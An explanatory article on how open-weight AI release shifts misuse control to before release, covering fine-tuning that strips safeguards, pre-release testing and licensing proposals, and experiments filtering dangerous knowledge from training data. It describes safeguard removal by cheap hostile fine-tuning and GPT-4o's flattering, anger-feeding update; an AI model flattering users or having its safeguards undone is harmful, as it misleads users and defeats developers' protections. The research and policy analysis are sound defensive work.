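# How open-weight release moves the control of AI misuse to before the release

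## What a developer can no longer control once weights are public

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model and change it. A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or authorises, and users reach it through an interface. Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a weapon. The developer of a closed model can act against misuse while it is happening, but the developer of an open-weight model has to do its part before release, and after that the work falls to other people.

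### Weights, closed models and open source

A language model predicts the next fragment of text by turning the text so far into numbers and combining them with billions of stored numbers, called weights. The program that does this is short and fairly generic, so nearly everything that makes one model better or more dangerous than another lies in the weights. The larger of the two models that OpenAI published in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training it took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, but the finished model is a 60.8-gibibyte download that runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model needs as little as 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have.

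With a closed model, the weights stay on the server. A customer opens an account and sends a request over the internet, and the server runs the model and returns the answer. The developer can therefore read, refuse or record every request.

People often call open-weight models "open source", which is a little misleading. Programmers write source code, and anyone who has it can study the program and rebuild it. Weights are produced by training, and reading them tells a person very little. The closest equivalent to source code is the training data together with the code that ran the training, and developers often keep those private. OpenAI withheld both when it released gpt-oss, keeping its most valuable intellectual property to itself, as Goldman (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*. The missing data is a serious loss for a scientist who wants to know why a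 model behaves as it does, but it matters little to a misuser, who only needs to run and modify the model.

### The controls on a closed model, one by one

Once weights are public, a developer can no longer control who uses the model. A provider that keeps its weights private can ask who somebody is before opening an account, and can reserve its riskier models for customers it has vetted. These checks are far from perfect. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic switched the models off for everybody because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. But Anthropic at least had a point at which it could check users. The weights of gpt-oss are on Hugging Face, a public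 site for sharing models, to which OpenAI itself directs users. A developer could require identification before each download, though an article in Just Security objects that this would destroy "the core of open access". Even then, the first person to pass the check could give the file to somebody who would not.

Filters are separate programs, often small models themselves, that read each request and answer and block the harmful ones. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave them out, which takes no skill. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls such safeguards trivial to disable, but says they have some use against accidents and misuse by unsophisticated users, and that companies building products on the model can use them ready-made.

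Refusals remain in a released model because the developer trains them into the weights, but users can remove them, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data. The UK AI Security Institute reports that dozens of examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current safeguards of this kind. Changing a released model to remove safeguards or add harmful abilities is called tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

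Usage monitoring catches misuse that a filter misses, because one request may look innocent when a month of requests from the same account does not. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it lost some goodwill by requiring that customers' data be kept for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks, the tricks users employ to get round a model's safeguards. When people run a downloaded model themselves, the developer sees none of their prompts or the model's answers. Casper and colleagues observe that researchers also struggle to find out how far open-weight models spread and what people do with them, which makes it hard to weigh the models' harms against their benefits or to tell where an intervention would help.

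The developer of a closed model can monitor accounts and ban customers who misuse it. A banned customer may return under another name, so even then a ban is more an inconvenience than a barrier. People who run downloaded weights don't need an account with the developer, so the developer can't ban them.

When the developer of a closed model patches it, every user gets the change at the next request because there is, in effect, only one copy. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, and most honest users will probably switch to it, but anyone who found the flaw useful will keep the old file.

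For the same reason, a developer cannot withdraw the copies people already have. Taking down the official download still slows the model's spread, and the UK AI Security Institute suggests that a safer replacement can make the old model obsolete sooner.

All this applies to people who run a model on machines they control. Many others use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can check, filter, log and ban much as the original developer would have. Control over those users has passed to the hosting company, but only for as long as they choose to use its service.

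### Two releases by one company

Within a few months in 2025, OpenAI released both closed and open-weight models. The closed release was an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI began sending out on Thursday 24 April and which reached every user by the next day. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the repair. Staff watched the early signals for two days and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, which removed much of the harm at once. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

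OpenAI's checks before launch missed the fault. Test scores looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them. OpenAI found the problem by watching the model in use, and could fix it because it had the only copy.

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss for more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post reproduced by Gizmodo. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, a research lead at the company, as saying "This one can't be deprecated," meaning that OpenAI could not retire the model. In the model card of 5 August, OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals or to do harm directly,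 and that it could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access. Casper and colleagues, who contrast gpt-oss with GPT-4o on this point, put downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face at over 3 million a month.

If gpt-oss had had a fault like flattery, OpenAI could only have posted improved weights and asked people to switch. Flattery is not misuse, and the comparison does not imply that gpt-oss had such a fault.

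### The weak controls that remain

A licence sets the terms on which people may use the weights. OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard and very permissive open-source licence, together with a usage policy. Terms like these can influence companies, universities and cloud providers, which have lawyers and something to lose, but they will not deter someone already prepared to commit a serious crime. The developer also won't easily learn of a breach, because it can't see how people use the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that statistical tests for whether one model descends from another might help with enforcement.

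A hosting site can remove a model, which makes it harder to find by chance but does little to stop someone who is looking for it or has already downloaded it. Hugging Face's rules forbid models meant for breaking into systems or writing malicious code, and in October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, that its uploader advertised for offensive cyber operations. Other models by the same uploader stayed up, including one said to refuse only 7.5% of harmful requests, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. In July the site had held more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Sites remove few such models, and stricter enforcement would still not reach copies held elsewhere, as a case of ordinary malware illustrates. Security researchers found five collections of malicious model files on Hugging Face, and by 29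 November 2026 the site had disabled all five. That day, Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found an identical copy of one file still available on another site, Ollama, which showed 173 downloads. People who had already downloaded a file from either site also still had their copies.

The US government is reportedly considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare, a site on national security law. The order would not reach hosts in other countries or private copies.

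The third place to apply a rule is the computing itself, because people without suitable hardware have to rent it. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large AI models (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). That proposal never took effect, but a narrower rule did on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule is meant to stop such companies from getting round the limits on chip exports by renting in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American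 Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of combined chip speed. An H100 chip has a rating of a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 of them. The rule can hinder a company that wants to train a new large model, but it cannot affect someone running gpt-oss-120b, which needs one chip. Fine-tuning away a model's safeguards also takes little computing power. The same rule abolished the previous administration's export classification for model weights, which had never covered openly published weights.

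### Where in a model's life misuse can still be prevented

Set out by stage, the two kinds of model look alike at the beginning and very different at the end.

| Stage | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The developer can leave out dangerous material | The same, and users must supply what is missing |
| Training | The developer can teach the model to refuse | The same, but users can tamper with the result |
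| Testing | The developer can test the model as users will meet it, filters included | The developer must also test what an attacker could turn the model into |
| Release | The developer can widen access in steps, and narrow it again | The developer can widen access in steps until it publishes the weights |
| Use | Customer checks, filters, monitoring, bans, patches, withdrawal | Licences, hosting sites and computing rules, all weak; defences outside the model |

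OpenAI used the early stages with gpt-oss. It filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data, trained the models to refuse illicit requests, and fine-tuned a copy of the larger model to be harmful to see what an attacker might be able to do with it. It could have gone more slowly at the fourth stage. Casper and colleagues describe staged releases in which a developer first gives access to a small group of testers, or keeps some of the model's layers on its own server, and watches how people use the model before releasing it in full. Once the weights are public, prevention depends on outside defences, such as patching the software that attackers would exploit or screening orders for synthetic DNA. How well these defences work doesn't depend on which model the attacker used.

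### Gatekeeping, and three views of where control should sit

If the important decisions come before release, it matters who makes them. Under central gatekeeping, one or a few bodies have the authority to decide who may build, release or use a model. These arrangements differ widely in who decides, whom they have authority over, what grounds they decide on, and whether anyone can reverse the decision.

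The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 formally applied to foreign nationals, but in effect it applied to every customer of the two models. The department cited national security without giving details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which it considered minor because other public models could find the same software flaws. The order could be reversed. The government lifted it on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and customers had the model back the next day. Anthropic objected more to the procedure than to the power itself, since it wants government to be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent and fair statute.

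A company that keeps its model closed decides which customers can use it and on what terms, and it can change its decision about any of them. With open weights, a body that decides whether a model may be released can later reverse a refusal but not an approval, and it has to give that approval before anyone has seen what the public does with the model.

People who accept this still disagree about what to do. Some would require a model to pass a test or obtain permission before its developer publishes the weights, because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. Others would keep dangerous knowledge out of the model and harden it against tampering, so that the published weights are less useful for misuse. A third group would let weights circulate and concentrate on defences outside the model and on the systems through which AI affects the world. The International Center for Law & Economics,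 a think tank, counts cloud services, identity systems and security tools among these systems.

The camps overlap. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) recommends safety testing and staged release, research into separating dangerous abilities from general ones, and help for defenders. Thinking Machines Lab, which published it, releases open-weight models itself and calls their release irreversible.

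## The case for testing or approving models before their weights are released

Nobody can recall published weights, so releasing a dangerous model is a permanent mistake, whereas holding back a safe one for a month only delays its release. This makes it worth taking some time to check whether a model is dangerous before publishing it, even if most turn out to be harmless.

Regulators often tighten the rules only after a product has hurt somebody, which works badly for open-weight models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, grant that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of these models, but warn that people may discover a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after somebody has misused it.

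Leaving the judgement to each developer is also risky, because every week of delay costs the developer money, while an epidemic would mostly harm other people. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, give an example from 2025. Anthropic had flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially able to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At the time, R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, and anyone could download it. R1 may well have been less dangerous, since general benchmarks don't measure knowledge of weapons, but no common standard required DeepSeek to check.

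### Amodei's statement of July 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is probably the best-known advocate of testing, and people often mistake his position for support for a ban. In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies signed a letter defending open weights, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied on Anthropic's site in a post that Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) covered on 27 July. He wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

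He objects that the ban would miss the people he worries about. Someone planning a biological attack is unlikely to be a legitimate American business, and could still download the model. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. (Alignment risks, unlike misuse, arise when a model acts on aims its developer did not intend.) He welcomes proposals that exempt less capable models entirely, such as models from startups and universities. He thinks open weights may carry more risk than closed ones because the developer loses control of them, but he wants to use tests to decide case by case. He adds that testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

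The same post calls for tighter controls on chips and for action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Both measures are mainly about the Chinese state.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release that falls short of high safety standards. This power would turn testing into release approval, because a developer could not publish a model that failed. Amodei's July post does not specify what should happen to a model that fails. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, again includes testing and auditing among his principles for legislation.

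Only a closed model's release can be reversed. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) offers lawmakers several possible remedies against a developer whose models pose a catastrophic risk: fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixes the problem, and, in extreme cases, an order to restrict access to models already in use. Once a model's weights were public, an order to restrict access would accomplish almost nothing, and fines and deployment bans could only deter developers.

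### Openness in proportion to the evidence

The Centre for Future Generations proposes tiered release, in which a developer opens a model only as far as the evidence of safety allows. Özcan and colleagues would have government AI safety institutes set the risk thresholds and testing methods. The developer could then make a safety case, a structured argument with precise claims about the model's safety and evidence for each. Özcan and colleagues expect that most systems could remain fully open. A model above the threshold but useful to science would go only to vetted researchers. Some models might never qualify for any open tier, and they concede that this would leave most of the world without access to those models.

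Tiered release places a heavier burden of proof on the developer than Amodei's proposals do. He would let the government block a model if it finds, in light of an outside assessment, that the risks are unacceptable. Under tiered release, the developer must keep the weights private unless it has credible evidence that it can mitigate the risks. The difference matters most when test results are inconclusive, which they often are. However, Amodei's comparison with aircraft points towards the stricter rule, since unclear test results are not grounds for certifying an aeroplane.

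### Own threshold, mandatory testing, licensing and ban

Much of the quarrel over "regulating open weights" comes from running together four designs that give very different powers to government.

| Design | Who decides on release | If the model looks dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own threshold | The developer | The developer follows its own policy, or changes it |
| Mandatory testing | The developer, after a test the law requires | The developer may still publish |
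| Licensing (release approval) | A public body or an assessor it authorises | The developer may not publish |
| Ban | The legislature or government, for a whole category | Test results make no difference |

Meta set its own threshold for release in its safety policy. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says an early version sorted models into moderate, high and critical risk, and interprets this to mean that Meta would not publish the weights of a dangerous model. OpenAI also made the decision itself when it delayed and tested gpt-oss, concluding that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this standard moves with every new release by a competitor, and that nobody outside the company oversees it.

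Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026 would require developers to give the National Security Agency the weights of a frontier model, and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release so that the agency can test it. Developers would not need the agency's approval or have to fix what it found, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The bill covers any model that "could be modified to exhibit" dangerous performance, which is sensible wording for open weights because it accounts for tampering. OpenAI's proposal of June 2026 was similar in that its evaluator could not block a deployment, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that by September OpenAI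 was asking Congress for "pre-deployment evaluation gates", a term that could mean either required tests or a power to block deployment.

Testing a model before release has some value even if the tester cannot block the release. The results can warn the people who would have to defend against the model, and a developer that released it despite a written warning would be expected to justify that decision afterwards. The federal testing scheme of August 2026 is voluntary and cannot block a release, and it exempts open-weight models from American companies, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). If the reason for testing is that a release cannot be undone, the scheme exempts the releases that most need testing.

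Licensing lets someone other than the developer decide whether a model can be released. In September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe and let the company challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). They had not yet published a text. Such a law has to define release in a way that includes making weights available for download. One House bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying", which appears to cover published weights.

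A ban removes harmless models along with dangerous ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*). Neither Amodei nor the Centre for Future Generations proposes a ban.

### Staged release, step by step

Staged release, with a check each time the developer widens access, is compatible with every design except a ban. A full sequence based on the tiers that Özcan and colleagues describe and on what developers already do would go roughly like this.

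1. The developer tests the model privately, and fine-tunes a copy to be as harmful as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It learns the least that an attacker could achieve, because outsiders may be more inventive than its staff.
2. Selected outsiders use the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which they can experiment without getting the weights. Specialists in biology or computer security may find abilities that the staff did not know to look for. The developer can record every session and end it.
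3. The developer opens the hosted model to the public. It now learns what customers and would-be misusers really ask for, which jailbreaks spread and how much its filters miss. If something goes badly wrong it can go back a step.
4. Vetted researchers receive the weights under an agreement, much as approved scientists get data from UK Biobank, a store of medical and genetic records. They can measure how cheaply fine-tuning removes the safeguards and what abilities it can add.
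5. The developer publishes the weights. From then on it depends on download counts, research papers and the news.

The developer learns most about how people use the model from the hosted steps, but little about what people could do with the weights. It can learn that by giving the weights to researchers, but it then gives up most of its control. The programmer who writes as antirez points out that a model is only a few terabytes of data, and that one person with access and the wrong goals could leak it.

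antirez draws the opposite conclusion from this, namely that leaks from closed laboratories are the real risk. Open models, on this account, come out after testing and after similar models have been available through an interface for some time. There is something in that. The industry as a whole does run a kind of staged release, with closed models going first. But what Anthropic or OpenAI learns by watching its customers reaches an open-weight developer only if the company publishes it, and it concerns a model with its filters on.

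### Meta's decision on Muse Spark

In April 2026 Meta, known for its open-weight Llama models, released Muse Spark as a closed model. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, said the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing" (quoted in Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*).

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, largely supports the safety reason, though the remark about open release is Wang's. Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would materially help someone cause chemical or biological harm, so it rated the model "high risk". It then lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" because of its mitigations, which were refusals, systems for detecting persistent malicious use, and monitoring of suspicious behaviour over time. Somebody who had the weights could soon get around all of these. Meta's finding of acceptable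 risk therefore applies to Muse Spark as Meta hosts it, in the Meta AI assistant, and would not apply to a downloaded copy.

The same document also contains the best argument against withholding the weights. Meta ran its tests of the bottlenecks in making and using such weapons on three unnamed open-source models as well. On the chemical test, Muse Spark scored 66.7 and the best of the three scored 53.3. On the biological test, that open model scored 56.3 and Muse Spark scored 50.0. Both scored 92.0 on carrying out the operation. If those tests measure the right things, anyone seeking help with a biological weapon could already get about as much from a model they can download as from Muse Spark.

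Meta may also have had commercial reasons, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted. This is a standing weakness of a threshold that a company sets and applies itself. For the successor model, Meta could not rule out "high risk" in cybersecurity either, before mitigations, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026).

### When a test is worth its delay

The following calculation is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. A test is worth the delay it causes when

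s × p × H × r × (1 − c) > t × B

The left side is the harm that the test can be expected to prevent. Here p is the chance that the model is dangerous, and s is the chance that the test catches a dangerous model. H is the harm a dangerous model would do if nobody ever recalled it, and r is the share of that harm done before the developer can recall it. For open weights, r is 1 because the developer can never recall them. The chance that somebody releases an equivalent model anyway is c. The right side is the benefit lost by waiting, which is the delay t multiplied by the benefit B that the model would bring per unit of time.

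Suppose 2% of models like this one are dangerous, the test catches half of those, and a dangerous model would do $50 billion of harm. Testing takes one month, and the model is worth $200 million a month to its users. For the closed model, assume the developer notices the harm and withdraws the model after a tenth of it has occurred.

| | Closed model | Open model, equivalent unlikely | Open model, equivalent very likely |
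|---|---|---|---|
| s × p × H | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| r | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Expected harm prevented | $40 million | $400 million | $50 million |
| Cost of the delay | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Worth testing? | No | Yes | No |

With the same c, the test is worth ten times as much for the open model, only because nobody can withdraw that model after release. But if an equivalent model is 90% likely to appear anyway, nearly all of that advantage disappears. For the open model, the test breaks even at c = 0.6.

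A test of an open model has to find out what the model could do after tampering, so s may be lower than for a closed one. Halving s in the middle column makes the benefit equal to the cost. The inequality also leaves out false alarms. If a regulator wrongly blocked 5% of safe models for a year each, that would add about $118 million to the expected cost, and the middle column would still pass, but by a smaller margin. Under mandatory testing without a veto, the left side must also be multiplied by the chance that the developer acts on the result. For some harms, r is high even with a closed model, because switching off a server does not take back a recipe that somebody has already copied. This is a reason to test closed models too.

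The value of c depends largely on who is releasing the model. According to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, the UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. If a company at the frontier published its best weights, it would give people abilities they could not otherwise download for some months, so c would start low and rise as other developers caught up. The benefit of withholding the weights for those months depends on what defenders do in that time. For a company that only matches existing open models, c is close to 1. Özcan and colleagues observe that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks of OpenAI's careful testing of gpt-oss, without comparable evaluations.

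A rule can also change c. If it binds only one company, competitors release equivalent models instead, but if it binds every capable developer, those models have to pass the test too. Amodei's case therefore depends on his condition that testing be global, and Hedlin notes that most capable open-weight models are now Chinese.

### Whether such rules protect incumbents

David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics argue that safety rules risk regulatory capture, because they could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Axios points out that closed laboratories stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open weights. Forkast, a news site, calls Amodei's plan a regime of "high-barrier compliance that favors established incumbents". In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya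 finds his position defensible in principle but notes that it also suits a well-capitalised developer.

The usual reply is that less capable models would be exempt. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That would exempt nearly every startup and university. It would probably also exempt a company of any size whose largest model was gpt-oss-120b. Training that model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which comes to under 8 × 10^24 operations even at the chips' full rated speed in the usual number format for training. An exemption that wide makes it hard to argue that the rule is aimed at small competitors. The exemption may be too wide, and Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on abilities may have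 to replace the proposed one as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

To limit favouritism, the framework also suggests requiring the agency to seek its remedies in court and to hold equally capable models to the same standards. King & Spalding report that leading AI companies were also proposing a self-regulatory body at the time to oversee safety standards, modelled on the one American brokers use to police themselves. The charge of capture applies more strongly to that proposal, because the body's members would help set the standards for their own challengers.

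The exemption does nothing for an open-weight developer that reaches the frontier, which is the kind of developer incumbents have most reason to fear. Even a neutral test would be harder for it to pass. Muse Spark passed Meta's own threshold as a hosted product because Meta could count its monitoring and refusals, but the same model would probably have failed as a download. Above a certain level of ability, a single standard for open and closed models could therefore work much like a ban on open weights. Supporters of testing can answer that the two kinds of release differ in risk and that a fair test should show it. That is a good answer unless an equivalent model is already available, in which case the rule blocks the open-weight release but gives the public very little protection.

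## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Muse Spark's safety rating depended on refusals and monitoring. A model that never learned how to make a weapon would need these safeguards much less. Under the second view of where control should sit, the developer keeps dangerous material out of the training data and can then publish the weights without anyone having to monitor users.

Some holders of this view build open-weight models themselves. The research group EleutherAI, in *Deep Ignorance*, a post accompanying a paper of the same name, objects that most work on open-weight safety has tried to adapt safeguards designed for closed models, even though fine-tuning undoes those safeguards easily and sometimes by accident. The group would start with the training data instead, reasoning that a model that has not learned how to make a bomb is unlikely to help a bomber much, even if it never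 refuses a request. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call data curation the leading candidate for protecting open-weight models, because a user cannot reactivate an ability that the model never had. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models.

The argument holds only if a filter can find nearly all the dangerous material and if putting the knowledge back takes a lot of effort. Experiments since 2025 suggest that finding the material is easier than preventing people from putting the knowledge back.

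### A filter for biology

Several developers had reported filtering their training data for safety, but according to EleutherAI none had described what they removed or measured the effect. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch, one on ordinary text and others on the same text after filtering. The models were otherwise identical, so any difference between them came from the filter. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

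The training text contained more than 400 million documents, too many for experts to read. O'Brien and colleagues began with 24,453 scientific papers already labelled as related to biological threats, and used a language model to extract about 6,000 characteristic terms from them. A simple program then searched every document for these terms. Around 90% of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training set. A small classifier, a model trained only to sort documents, then checked the rest and rejected those that were about biological threats. This second check was meant to keep harmless text, since an article about food poisoning may well use the word "pathogen" twice. The classifier needed about 0.83% as much computing as the training, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips.

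The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two listed terms, 8% to 9% of the total. A less strict version used the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more specialist text. EleutherAI considers the less strict version better. It lowered scores on questions about biological threats almost to chance with no notable loss elsewhere, while the strictest version slightly reduced the model's general knowledge.

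The questions came from WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of background knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of them right, compared with an expected 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also stress that the knowledge tested is harmless in itself. A low score is indirect evidence that a model would be less useful to someone planning an attack, and nobody has measured that usefulness directly.

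### Ten thousand steps of hostile fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the filtered models on the 24,453 papers, the same literature the exam questions come from. They used each paper twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 weight updates. The filtered models improved but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one. The best safeguards that developers can add after training, including forms of unlearning, failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

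Fine-tuning without harmful intent also left the effect of filtering intact. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats, the safeguards added after training broke down, but the filtered models learned nothing dangerous. This matters because companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models for their own purposes, and most of them don't want to remove a safeguard.

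EleutherAI claims only that its filter provides resistance. It does not expect the filter to withstand unlimited amounts of good data, but hopes it will stop people who can't get that data. The cost of training would not stop an attacker. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one such attack at about $50, provided the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a model. The paper describes this as reversing the safeguard for less than $100, which slightly overstates the result, because the model had not quite caught up when training ended. Full reversal might cost more, but the difference would presumably not deter someone prepared to spend $100 on a biological weapon.

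O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model falsehoods. They had another model rewrite the papers to include errors, then mixed the results into the training text. This did no better than filtering alone, and the false papers often raised the model's score. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess well in a multiple-choice test.

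### When the missing information is in the prompt

Filtering the training data keeps facts out of a model, but the model can still use those facts when they appear in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions written from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt.

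This is a serious limit because many people now run models with search tools, which automatically fetch documents and add them to the prompt. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see these documents, so some of the monitoring that filtering was supposed to make unnecessary is still needed.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with a search tool could read the documents without the model, so the model adds little. That is true of their own test, where each answer was in a single abstract and a layman could have found it, but it is less obviously true of a real project. A novice may be able to download 50 papers but not understand them, or not notice which steps they leave out, and a good model could help with both. However, such work probably also draws on a lot of background knowledge, which the filtered model would lack. The experiment doesn't show which of these matters more,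 and the answer may change as models get better at learning from the documents they are given.

One of the safeguards added after training did stop the models from using the abstracts, but it failed when the attacker also fine-tuned the model. No combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood the abstracts and fine-tuning together.

### Removing words instead of documents

Filtering by document is crude because one document can cover several subjects. An article about the war in Syria may contain one sentence on how sand flies spread a disease. Dropping the article also removes its history and politics, while keeping it teaches the model a little medicine, and such fragments add up. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early model, on English documents, but it learned some French from the occasional French phrases in them.

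In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens, or fragments of text. A classifier marked each token in the training text that belonged to the unwanted subject. Language models learn by predicting tokens, so in one version the model could read the marked tokens but never practised predicting them. In the stricter version, a blank marker replaced them, so the model never saw them. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models, with at most 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. They wanted to remove knowledge of medicine but keep knowledge of biology, the subject closest to it.

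They measured the filter's success by how little computing an unfiltered model needed to match the filtered model's loss on medical text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts each next token, and it falls as training goes on. For the largest model with the medical tokens removed, an unfiltered model needed only one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, it needed about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on questions from medical licensing and entrance exams, and one answered a patient's question by explaining that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Their results in subjects outside biology and medicine did not suffer.

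Compared with unlearning, restoring the medical knowledge by fine-tuning took 13 times as much text after token removal and 1.5 times as much after document filtering. Removing tokens was therefore almost nine times as durable as removing documents, at least at this size.

Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions, although some researchers had argued that a model has to know a subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. After some training in refusal, their token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and did not start refusing ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Their explanation for the token-filtered model's success is that it only needs to distinguish words it was trained on from words it wasn't. An attacker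 could still remove the refusals, but a company hosting the model for the public would want them.

The weak point is the classifier. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to its labels, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. Setting the filter to remove more than necessary restored much of its effectiveness, but the model also lost some of its other knowledge. They also warn that the tendency for filtering to work better on larger models might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses.

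### GRAM's removable modules

A filter withholds the same knowledge from every user, including a vaccine laboratory with good reasons to want a model that covers virology. Training a separate model for each kind of customer would cost far too much. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose training one model that holds its knowledge of sensitive subjects in parts the developer can remove. Most of them work at the company AE Studio, and they developed the method, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), with Anthropic.

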